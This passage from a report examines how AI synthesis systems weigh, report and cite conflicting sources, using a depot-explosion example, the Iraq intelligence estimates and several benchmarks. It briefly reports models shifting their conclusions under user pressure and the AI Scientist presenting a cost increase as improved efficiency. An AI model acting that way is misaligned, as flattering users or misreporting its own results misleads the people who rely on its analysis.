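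The ratings measure qualities such as insight, breadth and evidence, not how often the models identified the true cause. The models also had several steps to work in when they used the techniques, but only one in the baseline. Those that improved might have done just as well with extra steps and no techniques. A fairer test would allow the same amount of work in both versions and score the answers against causes that investigators had established.

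Other recent work is further from testing accuracy. *GroundWork* (2026) describes software that lets an analyst set out competing judgments and check them against a collection of documents with a language model's help. Its evaluation used example scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether analysts find the software useful, but not whether it leads them to better conclusions.

### Whether the matrix records the reasoning

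A matrix that a model writes after giving its answer cannot have influenced that answer. Writing the matrix first is better, but the model may already favor an explanation and choose marks to fit it. Asking the model would not settle whether it did this, because Naphade found that models are often poor at identifying what influenced them.

Pressure from a user could make this worse. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change them when pressed toward a particular result. The study did not test structured techniques, but a model that changes its conclusion under pressure could also change the marks in a matrix, and the result would still look like careful analysis.

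Developers could test whether a model uses its matrix by editing the marks. Suppose the model has removed the copied reports from the depot matrix, leaving two inconsistencies for a missile and one each for an accident and sabotage. A tester changes the satellite row so that it counts against an accident and sabotage instead of a missile, then has the model continue from the edited matrix. A missile now has one inconsistency and the others have two each. If the model still favors an accident and gives no reason for overriding the count, its conclusion probably did not come from the matrix.

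A model could pass this test even if it chose the original marks to suit an answer. To check, the tester could give it the same five reports several times, sometimes adding that the user suspects a missile. If the marks regularly shift toward a missile when the prompt includes that suspicion, the model is fitting the matrix to the user's expectation.

Developers could also have ordinary software count the inconsistencies and show the result beside the model's conclusion. Any mismatch like those of the nine British analysts would then be obvious. But the software would not detect copied reports, so someone would still have to merge the rows for the ministry, the news agency and the social media channel before the count.

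## Reporting disagreement between sources

A system that has compared the explanations must still decide how much of the disagreement to show. American intelligence officials made this decision twice in October 2002. On 1 October they issued a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, the one that relied on Curveball. On 4 October, a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force (Carnegie Endowment, 2004), they published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The white paper reached nearly the same conclusions but omitted many of the doubts and did not name the agencies that disagreed.

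### Two versions of one estimate

One dispute concerned high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Some agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while others thought they were for conventional weapons such as artillery rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares how the two texts handled this and other subjects:

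| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable, with a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau | Probable, with no dissent |
| Aluminum tubes | "Most agencies" linked them to uranium enrichment, but the Energy Department disagreed | "Most intelligence specialists" linked them to enrichment, but "some" disagreed |
| New drone | Probably for biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagreed | Most analysts thought it was probably for biological weapons |
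| Chemical weapons stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, with "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons program | "We judge" that it is active | It is active |

The State Department bureau's dissent takes up two paragraphs of the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but did not find a "compelling case" that Iraq had a coordinated program to get them. It thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq wanted so many and made little effort to keep the purchases secret. The white paper's readers learned only that "some" experts disagreed, so they could not examine the bureau's reasons.

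The phrase "most agencies" was misleading even in the classified text. It covered four agencies, but two of them mainly collect intelligence and do not analyze information from all sources. The agencies that do such analysis were evenly split on the tubes, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and the Energy Department and the State Department bureau on the other. The two dissents were not fully independent, because the bureau had accepted the Energy Department's technical judgment, though it added reasons of its own. The count could be four to two or two to two, depending on which agencies were included, so a reader needed to know who disagreed and why. The Energy Department had the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence had the main responsibility for analyzing drones.

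The drafters told the committee that the officer in charge had instructed them to avoid "we" because nobody had yet decided which part of the government would be named as the author. But a writer can avoid the pronoun and still express doubt. A 1998 white paper on Iraq used "we" only once and still kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

The other explanation was security. If Iraq learned that American experts found the rocket theory believable, it could use that theory as a cover story. This is a reasonable concern, but the white paper had already disclosed that some experts thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and withheld only who those experts were.

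The classified text had its own weaknesses. The statement that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium was on page 24, but the State Department bureau's opinion that the claims about Africa were "highly dubious" was on page 84. One of the bureau's analysts told the committee that many readers never get past the key judgments. A record of dissents also includes only the doubts that somebody has formally raised. Another of the bureau's analysts disagreed with the judgment on the drone but did not join the Air Force's dissent, and thought the rushed schedule was probably to blame. The key judgments recorded no dissent about Curveball's mobile laboratories.

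The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* later reprinted the declassified text and marked every passage missing from the public version. A synthesis system could likewise compare each summary it writes with the full report and restore any "probably" or named dissent that the summary left out.

### Kinds of conflict

The agencies disagreed about how to interpret evidence, but sources can conflict for other reasons. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right answer depends on why the sources conflict. They collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators sorted each question into one of five categories and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

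| Category | Example | Appropriate answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Sources date the Titanic's departure to "April 1912" or "10 April 1912" | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary answers | The "biggest" airport depends on whether size means land area or passengers | Combine the answers | 115 |
| Differing opinions or findings | Studies and advice disagree about fasting for people with diabetes | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
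| Outdated information | Sources give 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Prefer the newest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | One source gives the date of a television season's last episode as its premiere | Ignore the false source | 5 |

The annotators separated complementary answers from real disagreement by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers. The worker's report of a pump fire and the satellite analysts' report of a tank fire might pass this test, because a fire can spread between a pump and a tank. But one person could not reasonably accept both the missile and the accident explanations.

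The missile claim is hard to place in this scheme. If the ministry is wrong, its statement counts as misinformation and the system should ignore it. But whether the ministry is wrong is the point in dispute, so the system would have to settle the dispute before it could choose the category that determines how to report it. If it chooses "differing opinions or findings" instead, it should describe both sides neutrally, which would give the ministry's claim more credibility than its record justifies. The categories work best when the kind of conflict is obvious before anyone knows the answer, as with an old count of countries.

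Cattan and colleagues tested six model setups, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given only the question and the search results, the models responded appropriately 59 to 68 percent of the time. Supplying the correct category raised the score by about 24 points on average, while having the models predict the category first raised it by about 9. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted the right category 65.3 percent of the time.

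Questions on which sources held differing opinions were the hardest. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering handled only 36.2 percent of them appropriately. This rose to 73.3 percent when the model predicted the question's category and 87.9 percent when the researchers supplied it. Its bad answers typically gave only one view or strongly favored one. When the sources agreed or some were merely out of date, the model often expressed doubt that the evidence did not justify. A general instruction to be more balanced might therefore fix the one-sided answers but increase the unjustified doubt.

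*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest on 406 of the questions, in which the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right category 70.0 percent of the time. Removing the publication dates did not significantly change its accuracy. The model seems to recognize old pages from clues in their content, such as the word "former", so it might miss an outdated page without such clues.

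Five examples of misinformation are too few for a useful test, so Khatri and colleagues made more. They took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and, for each one, rewrote one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 52.1 percent of these cases as misinformation, compared with 3.1 percent of the unaltered versions. The researchers also tested 11 cheaper models that return a probability for each category instead of writing text. Most of these rarely chose misinformation as their top answer, but nearly all gave it a noticeably higher probability when a source gave a wrong answer. A system could use that probability as a warning to check the sources again, even when misinformation is not the top answer.

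The retest makes it somewhat less certain how much predicted categories help. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the share of answers rated appropriate rose from 87.9 percent without a category to 91.6 percent with a predicted one. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, it fell from 91.1 to 89.7 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Correct categories raised the share under both judges. Neither judge was given the search results, so their ratings don't measure whether balanced-sounding answers described the sources fairly.

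### Measuring one-sided answers

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure something narrower, which is whether an answer makes claims that some of its sources support and others contradict. Older measures usually treat all the documents as one body of evidence, so a claim passes if any document supports it. ConflictScore checks each document separately:

1. A language model splits the answer into small factual claims.
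2. It compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. Two formulas combine the labels:

conflict share = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents ÷ all claims

conflict ratio = average over all claims of [contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)]

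Lower values are better for both measures. Suppose a system answers the depot question with "A missile struck the depot." Reports A, B and C support this claim, and D and E contradict it, so the conflict ratio is 2/5. Without the two copies of the ministry's statement, one report supports the claim and two contradict it, so the ratio rises to 2/3. The copies make this one-sided answer look better than it is. They make "An accident caused the explosion" look worse, since removing them lowers its ratio from 3/5 to 1/3.

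| Answer, with all five reports | Conflict share | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "A missile struck the depot." | 1 | 0.4 |
| "The depot exploded. A missile struck it." | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "The ministry blames a missile, but other reports describe an accident." | 0 | 0 |
| "The depot exploded." | 0 | 0 |
| "Nothing happened at the depot." | 0 | 1 |

The third answer gets a perfect score because every report supports part of it and none contradicts it. The fourth also gets a perfect score, although it avoids the question. Adding an undisputed sentence, as in the second answer, halves both scores without making the answer fairer. The last answer is false, but its conflict share is zero because no report supports it. Anyone using ConflictScore therefore needs both numbers and a separate check that the answer covers the dispute.

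Liu and colleagues tested the method on 2,293 claims, each with a set of documents. It correctly classified whether the documents conflicted for 93.5 percent of the claims. They examined 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the test's labels. But many of the test cases were easy. Researchers had created some of the conflicts by rewriting passages, and many of the cases without a conflict paired one supporting document with two about unrelated questions. On real web pages about debatable questions, the method correctly identified 83.5 percent of the cases without a conflict.

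Liu and colleagues then had three models write three-paragraph reports from conflicting documents. Asking for balance barely changed the scores. GPT-5.4-Mini's conflict share was 0.513 with a plain prompt, 0.504 with a request to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and 0.502 with detailed rules for attributing claims and noting conflicts. Qwen3-32B improved slightly with the short request but did worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt.

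The reports may have improved more than these numbers indicate. If a model splits the two-sided depot sentence into "the ministry reports a missile" and "analysts report an accident", the method may count each part as a one-sided claim. The pair would then have a conflict share of 1 instead of 0, although the sentence in the report is unchanged. Liu and colleagues suspect that their detailed rules encouraged such two-sided sentences. Human readers would have to compare the reports to show whether the prompts or the measurement failed.

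Showing a model the conflicts that ConflictScore finds can improve its answers. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9 percent correctly with search results alone and 89.0 percent after ConflictScore had pointed out conflicts. It answered 86.8 percent correctly when it was instead told to consider the evidence carefully, without the conflict results. Some corrections introduced errors. One model changed a right answer about chewing gum in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are illegal, because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing it was illegal too. ConflictScore gives all documents equal weight, so it can show that sources disagree but not which ones to believe.

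### False balance

If AI systems reported every disagreement between sources, anyone who could publish a web page could create a dispute about anything. The Pravda network could spread a false story by getting a chatbot to present it as one of two sides, even if the chatbot didn't state it as true. Some of the chatbots that cited the network did present its claims this way.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) attributes false balance to journalists' well-meant wish to let readers hear both sides and decide. Presenting both sides works for opinions but can mislead when one side has the facts wrong. In one example, a commentator accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, then adds that it is fine for others to keep questioning it. The work also cites a 2020 study by Barrera and colleagues as evidence that a false claim can sway readers even when a fact-check accompanies it. Labeling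 a claim as false may therefore not undo all the harm of repeating it.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found that three small open models did not shift toward false balance when users doubted established science. The prompts asked about climate change, vaccines and evolution in tones from neutral to strongly skeptical, and Cheon counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged or presented two equal sides. Llama-3.1-8B asserted the consensus on climate change about three times as often when the user was strongly skeptical, while Mistral-7B hardly changed.

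Other results were less reassuring. Llama became slightly weaker at rebutting vaccine myths when the user was skeptical. Over five rounds of increasing pressure about the climate, it corrected myths more firmly but stated facts less firmly. These are small, older models, and they answered from memory about subjects that their training data probably covered with plenty of reliable material. That differs from the task of a synthesis system that has just read three pages denying an established fact.

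### Refusing to choose

A system can also be so careful about disagreement that it never reaches a conclusion. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models questions with two to four research abstracts each. In 780 cases the findings opposed each other, and nothing in the abstracts explained why. The models had to give one main conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. Even when the researchers told them the kind of conflict and how to handle it, the models' conclusions matched the reviewers' only 4 to 34 percent of the time. An automated analysis found that in 69 percent of the failures, the models did not commit to any main conclusion.

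One of these cases concerns how the hormone ANP affects renin, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. Some rat studies found that ANP stimulated renin, while others found that ANP inhibited it, and the reviewers chose inhibition. They were supposed to favor stronger kinds of evidence, such as randomized trials over preliminary findings, and to keep only cases in which one conclusion was clearly better supported.

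It is debatable how many of the refusals were mistakes. An algorithm proposed each reference answer before the reviewers saw it, which may have influenced them. Some of the stronger models did give an answer, but it was different from the reference answer and also had support in the abstracts. The researchers also built the sets of abstracts by looking for two papers on each side of a question. If 50 studies had found inhibition and two had found stimulation, a model would still have received an even split. A search tool that looks for opposing pages could create the same false impression, so a system that uses one should also estimate how common each view is.

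The benchmarks reward different behavior. Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary when research findings conflict, which would fail Zhang and colleagues' test because it does not commit to a conclusion. ConflictScore would penalize the conclusion Zhang and colleagues want, unless the same claim included the opposing findings. Training a system to do well on one of these tests could easily make it worse on another. The tests differ partly because their users have different needs. Someone curious about a debate may want an overview of the positions, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which side has the better evidence.

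### Listing, weighing and judging

A system could report the depot dispute in at least three ways:

- **List the views.** "The ministry says a missile struck the depot. Satellite analysts found that the fire began inside a tank. A worker says a pump caught fire."
- **Weigh the views.** "Two apparently independent accounts suggest an accident. The claim of a missile comes only from the ministry, although a news agency and a social media channel repeated it."
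- **Give a verdict and record the dissent.** "An accident probably caused the explosion. The ministry blames a missile, but three of its last five claims of enemy attack were false."

Listing the sources' views is right when the question is about values, since evidence alone cannot settle whether people are fundamentally good. It is also right when the system has no basis for ranking the sources, as in the first hours after an event. Its main weakness is that a list looks neutral but makes the views seem equally strong, even if the evidence for some is weaker. A list of the sources' views would also leave out sabotage.

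Weighing the sources suits factual questions on which they differ in quality or independence but the evidence does not justify a firm conclusion. It takes more work, since the system has to find out which sources copied others and explain why one account deserves more weight. It also exposes the system to more criticism because readers can dispute the weights, but this is an advantage if the system has stated its reasons.

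A verdict is appropriate when one answer has clearly better support, especially if the reader has to act on it. Dissent should stay in the report if it comes from someone with relevant expertise or access, or if it would change the reader's decision. By the earlier calculation, the missile explanation has a probability of about 27 percent. A newspaper reader can treat it as the less likely explanation, but someone deciding whether to evacuate a neighboring depot cannot ignore it. A useful record of dissent names the dissenter, gives the reason and appears beside the judgment it disputes. The State Department bureau's dissent on Iraq's nuclear program nearly met this standard, but its dissent on African uranium appeared 60 pages away from the claim.

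Some disagreements do not belong in the answer. If sources disagree only because some are old, the reader needs the current figure and perhaps its date. The system can usually leave out a claim known to be false, unless the user asked about it or has probably seen it already. In those cases, it should give the correct answer first and then explain why the claim is wrong, so that the reader does not mistake the claim for a credible alternative.

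The right way to report a disagreement can also change as evidence arrives. Once the system has both the ministry's statement and the worker's account of a pump fire, it can list both explanations. After the satellite analysts publish their finding, it has enough evidence to conclude that an accident is more likely, but it should still report the ministry's claim alongside that conclusion until somebody has inspected the site.

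## Tracing each claim to its source

Suppose a synthesis system writes that an accident probably caused the depot explosion and that the ministry blames a missile. To check either statement, a reader has to find the report it came from. American intelligence agencies have a detailed rule that makes this possible, while AI answers usually have numbered links.

### What Directive 206 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out the rule in Intelligence Community Directive 206. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates the current text to 22 January 2015 and lists no later version. In April 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive, with a notice that all such policies were under review.

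ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to cite their sources in numbered endnotes. They must add one whenever they name a source directly, and whenever a judgment, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on a source. Each endnote gives the source's originator, title, date and page number, and an identifier for finding the document. It should point to the "most original source" that has the information in a usable form. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not merely to show how much they looked at.

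The directive also covers source quality. A source descriptor briefly describes what affects one source's credibility, such as its access, motives, expertise or age, or a possible attempt to deceive. A source summary statement assesses all the sources together. It should give their strengths and weaknesses, identify those that matter most to the main judgments, and explain where they corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI requires descriptors. It strongly encourages summary statements but does not require them, although a summary statement is the natural place to say that several reports came from one person.

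A companion standard from December 2024 covers public and commercial data and, Federal News Network reported, AI-generated material. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guidance for intelligence practitioners, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so a citation needs details such as the model's version, settings and prompt. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should name whoever created or owns the data and describe any changes to it.

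A numbered link in an AI answer usually gives only a page's address and title, so the reader has to work out who first reported the claim, how good that source is and which part of a long page is relevant. The page may also have changed since the system read it. To guard against this, the directive requires agencies to keep a record of sources that may change for at least a year.

An analyst can follow the directive and still misread a source. Descriptors of intelligence reports must come from the reports themselves, so if nobody attaches a fabrication warning to a report, the endnote will lack the warning too. This happened with the Iraqi exile group's source, whose report carried no such warning. Agencies may also issue urgent analysis without full sourcing and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days, which would be too late for commanders acting on a report like the reformatted ship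 report.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers often score an answer's citations with two measures:

citation precision = citations whose page supports the claim ÷ all citations

citation recall = claims that their cited pages fully support ÷ all claims that need support

Suppose an answer about the depot makes four claims:

1. The ministry blames a missile (cites B).
2. Satellite analysts found that the fire began inside a tank (cites D).
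3. A worker says that a pump caught fire (cites D).
4. Nobody was hurt (no citation).

Two of the three citations are right, so precision is 67 percent. Two of the four claims have full support from their own citations, so recall is 50 percent.

Some researchers also measure thoroughness, the share of all possible accurate citations that the system gave. If A, B and C all attribute the missile claim to the ministry, any of them could support the first claim. D could support the second and E the third. The answer gave two of these five possible citations, or 40 percent. Adding A and C to the first claim would raise both precision and thoroughness to 80 percent, but the reader would gain only a link to the original statement, not new evidence.

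A citation can go wrong in at least four ways, and precision and recall detect only two of them:

| Failure | Depot example | Score it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no citation | "Nobody was hurt" | Recall |
| The cited page does not support the claim | The answer cites D for the worker's account | Precision and recall |
| The page supports the claim, but the system did not use it | The system took the missile claim from C, then added a link to A | Neither |
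| The page only repeats another | The answer cites B for the ministry's statement | Neither |

A citation that the system adds after writing its answer may lead to a good page, but it doesn't show how the claim got into the answer. To test whether the page mattered, a developer could remove it and run the system again. The page probably mattered if the claim disappears. If the claim remains, the system may have taken it from another source to begin with, or it may have switched to a copy of the removed page. To detect a page that only repeats another, the developer has to compare the two and find out which came first.

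### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 303 questions to audit nine AI search engines and research agents as they stood in August 2025. ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates, supplied 168 of the questions, and experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied the other 135. The debate questions could be leading, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

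A language model split each answer into statements and judged which sources supported them. The researchers then calculated eight measures, based on problems that users had identified in an earlier study:

- **One-sided answer:** a reply to a debate question that lacks either a statement for the view in the question or a statement against it.
- **Overconfident answer:** a one-sided answer worded with the highest of five levels of confidence.
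- **Relevant statements:** the share of statements that help to answer the question.
- **Uncited sources:** the share of listed sources that the text never cites.
- **Unsupported statements:** the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.
- **Source necessity:** the share of listed sources needed to support everything that has support.
- **Citation accuracy:** the same as citation precision.
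- **Citation thoroughness:** the accurate citations as a share of all the possible accurate ones.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported | Citation accuracy | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
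| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 percent. The other three systems, the ordinary search modes of You.com, BingChat and Perplexity, had citation accuracy ranging from 40 to 68 percent. Perplexity's search mode gave one-sided answers to more than 83 percent of debate questions, nearly always in very confident language.

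A long source list did not mean an answer was well supported. YouChat's research agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer but never cited two-thirds of them.

An answer needed only one opposing statement to avoid the one-sided label, so the high rates are striking. But someone who asks why a government should ban bottled water has asked for one side's reasons, and giving them is not necessarily a failure. It becomes a problem if the user mistakes the answer for a full account. GPT-5's research agent argued for a ban when asked why there should be one, and against it when asked why there should not. The overconfidence measure adds only a check on tone. Copilot was one-sided almost every time but never counted as overconfident, because it hedged.

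The figures for unsupported statements are less reliable. In a check of 100 cases, the model's judgments of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. Its average report had about 30 statements and six citations, so if 58 percent of the citations were accurate, three or four statements had support. But if 97.5 percent of relevant statements were unsupported, the average report had fewer than one supported relevant statement. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements classed as irrelevant, or to a few unusual reports.

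The number of checks is also puzzling. GPT-5's average report had 142 statements and 18 sources, or about 2,600 pairs. Comparing every pair in 303 such reports would take nearly 800,000 judgments, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report only about 80,000 for all systems combined. The results are good evidence that these systems often cited pages that did not support their statements, but the exact rates for individual systems are unreliable.

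### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, reach more than two billion people. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, covered 55,393 trending searches entered between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the cited pages.

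They found that 11.0 percent of the claims, or about one in nine, lacked support:

- **Omitted (7.0 percent).** No cited page addressed the claim. One overview stated that Coachella tickets were available on the ticket site AXS, which none of its sources mentioned.
- **Incorrect (2.7 percent).** A cited page contradicted the claim. Another overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
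- **Ambiguous (1.4 percent).** The cited pages contradicted each other, as when two sources dated the film *Good Grief* to different years.

Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, including all 60 in these three categories. The method was lenient because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the nearest link did not. However, the researchers could not read posts on sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which made up about 14 percent of citations, so some claims marked "omitted" may have had support there.

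Better sources would probably not solve the problem. Google's overviews cited sites with higher credibility ratings than those in its ordinary first-page results, but the quality of a source had almost no correlation with whether it supported the claim.

Google appears not to have replied publicly to this study. It had earlier described overviews as backed by top web results and generally free of the hallucinations seen in other AI systems. It did respond to a separate test by the AI company Oumi in April 2026, objecting that the test had serious flaws and did not reflect what people search for, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. That objection has less force against Xu and colleagues, who used real trending searches, although more than a third of their overviews were about sports.

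Oumi tested overviews on short factual questions with known answers. It reported that about 91 percent gave the right answer, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported by their sources. According to The Decoder, accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37 to 56 percent.

The two studies' headline numbers conflict less than they appear to. Oumi counted an overview as unsupported if any claim in it failed, while Xu and colleagues counted individual claims, with an average of about 13 per overview. If each claim had an independent 11 percent chance of lacking support, only about 22 percent of overviews (0.89¹³) would be fully supported. Unsupported claims probably cluster in some overviews, so the real share would be higher, but a low error rate per claim can still leave most overviews with at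 least one unsupported claim.

### Errors passed between agents

Many deep research agents are teams of agents. Searchers find and condense pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each step can change a claim or lose its citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) presents a way to find where this happens.

Suppose a searcher summarizes report B as "The ministry says a missile struck the depot." A researcher shortens this to "A missile struck the depot," still citing B, and the orchestrator copies the sentence into the final report. Checking that report against B would show that B does not support the sentence, but not which agent introduced the error. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's output with that agent's own input. This locates the error in the researcher's output, which dropped "the ministry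 says," rather than in the orchestrator's, which repeated its input faithfully.

An AI judge first looks for passages in the input that support a sentence. It then discards passages without citations, and finally those whose citations do not appear with the sentence. The point at which the support runs out determines the type of error:

- **Hallucination:** the input never fully supported the sentence.
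- **Uncited input reliance:** the support depended on text that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had citations, but the agent dropped them all.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some citations but not enough to support the sentence.

The researchers applied this to three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks, with up to ten sentences per agent in each task. The table gives the share of sentences with a mistake:

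| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracting passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, writing summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents were most reliable when they handled one document at a time. MS-Agent's searcher worked this way and made almost no mistakes in its summaries, while AI-Q's searcher summarized all the results of a query together and made mistakes in most sentences. The systems also used different models for different roles, and TrajectoryKit ran entirely on a small model, so an agent's role alone does not explain every difference in reliability.

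A high error rate early in the process does not always damage the report, because the orchestrator leaves out much of what it receives. In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, yet 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

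Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes. They told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and they gave it passages from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. These changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points without lowering the quality of the reports. The gains are modest, but both changes are simple. Using original passages removes one retelling of the source, but a passage can lose its meaning out of context.

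Human annotators chose the same label as the AI judge for 76 percent of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.9 and 62.0 percent.

### Keeping contradictions visible

Even a perfect citation shows only evidence that supports a claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents keep a permanent, searchable network of links between claims and the evidence for and against them. The agent would check these links as it writes the report.

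One proposal is to judge an AI system that combines conflicting sources on four qualities. Provenance coverage is whether the claims in its report link to evidence, and provenance soundness is whether the linked evidence supports the claims. Contradiction transparency is whether the report shows where sources conflict. Audit effort is how much work a reader must do to check the report.

An ordinary activity log does not show which page supported which sentence. It might record only that an agent searched for "depot explosion", opened pages B and D and wrote a paragraph. Running the agent again may not recover the connection, because the model can make different choices. Search tools also match topics instead of conclusions, so a search for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom can return a study that found no effect. An agent may cite that study as support because it mentions both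 the treatment and the symptom.

Rasheed and colleagues also discuss a case in which a contradiction went unreported. The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, tried to reduce the computing cost of training a neural network. Its method increased both accuracy and computing cost, but its paper presented the result as improved training efficiency. Linking that claim to the cost measurements would have exposed the conflict. A second agent reviewing the paper can miss the conflict if it checks only whether the text is consistent with itself.

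Comparing claims with sources is most of the writer's work. To find contradictions, the writer must check claims against sources that the answer does not cite, so a report the size of GPT-5's has 2,600 pairs of claims and sources to compare. A machine can compare that many, but it will misjudge some, and a model could also invent the links. Ordinary software should therefore save each page and confirm that every quoted passage appears in it word for word. Someone must still judge whether the passage supports the claim.

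A good record should save the reader time. GPT-5's reports averaged about 200 citations. If each citation took two minutes to check, checking them all would take more than six hours. If the record showed the exact passage beside each claim and cut the time to 15 seconds per citation, it would take about 50 minutes. Checking a random sample is quicker but less certain. If one citation in ten is bad, a sample of 20 will contain no bad ones about 12 percent of the time. A reader with little time should start with the claims that a decision depends on.

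Some details can also endanger people. The depot worker might lose their job, or worse, if a public record named them. ODNI has agencies remove sourcing information from analysis before releasing it publicly, which protects sources but prevents outsiders from checking the work. A synthesis system could keep the worker's identity in a restricted record and publish only a description of their access.

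### A record for the depot answer

A full record would begin with the reports, and would show where each one came from:

| Report | Derived from | Source descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ministry | Nothing earlier in the pool | Three of its last five claims of enemy attack were false. Its access to the site is unknown. |
| B. News agency | A | Accurate record, but it added nothing to A. |
| C. Social media channel | B, and through it A | Opened last week and added nothing to B. |
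| D. Satellite analysts | Satellite images | Nearly all of about a dozen earlier findings were right. |
| E. Worker | The worker's own account | Works at the depot but has no record as a source. |

Each entry would also include the report's date, the passage used, a saved copy and the time the system retrieved the report. The entry for D would need the date and resolution of the images. The record should also include the evidence that B copied A, such as a line attributing the claim to the ministry, because someone may later discover that the agency did its own reporting.

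The record would then connect the reports to the answer's claims:

| Claim | Supported by | Contradicted by | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry blames a missile. | A | None | Statement by a source |
| The fire began inside a tank. | D | Possibly E, which describes a pump fire | Analysts' reading of images |
| An accident probably caused the explosion. | D and E | A | The system's own inference |

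No report states the last claim in those words, so the record should note its assumptions. The claim assumes that a missile would have been less likely to start a fire inside a tank, and none of the evidence rules out sabotage. The record should also identify the model, its prompt and its searches, and keep the notes that agents passed to each other, so that an investigator could find the step at which "the ministry says" was dropped.

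A reader who opens none of this would still benefit from a summary statement like the one in Directive 206:

> This answer relies mainly on the satellite finding. The worker's account also suggests an accident but places the fire at a pump. The missile claim has one original source, the ministry, and two other reports repeat it. Nobody has published an inspection of the site.

The links are also useful after publication. If the ministry withdraws its statement, software can follow the links from A to B and C and flag every claim that used any of the three. If the satellite analysts withdraw their finding, the case for an accident will depend on the worker alone, and the system should reconsider its answer.

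## Stating how likely and how certain

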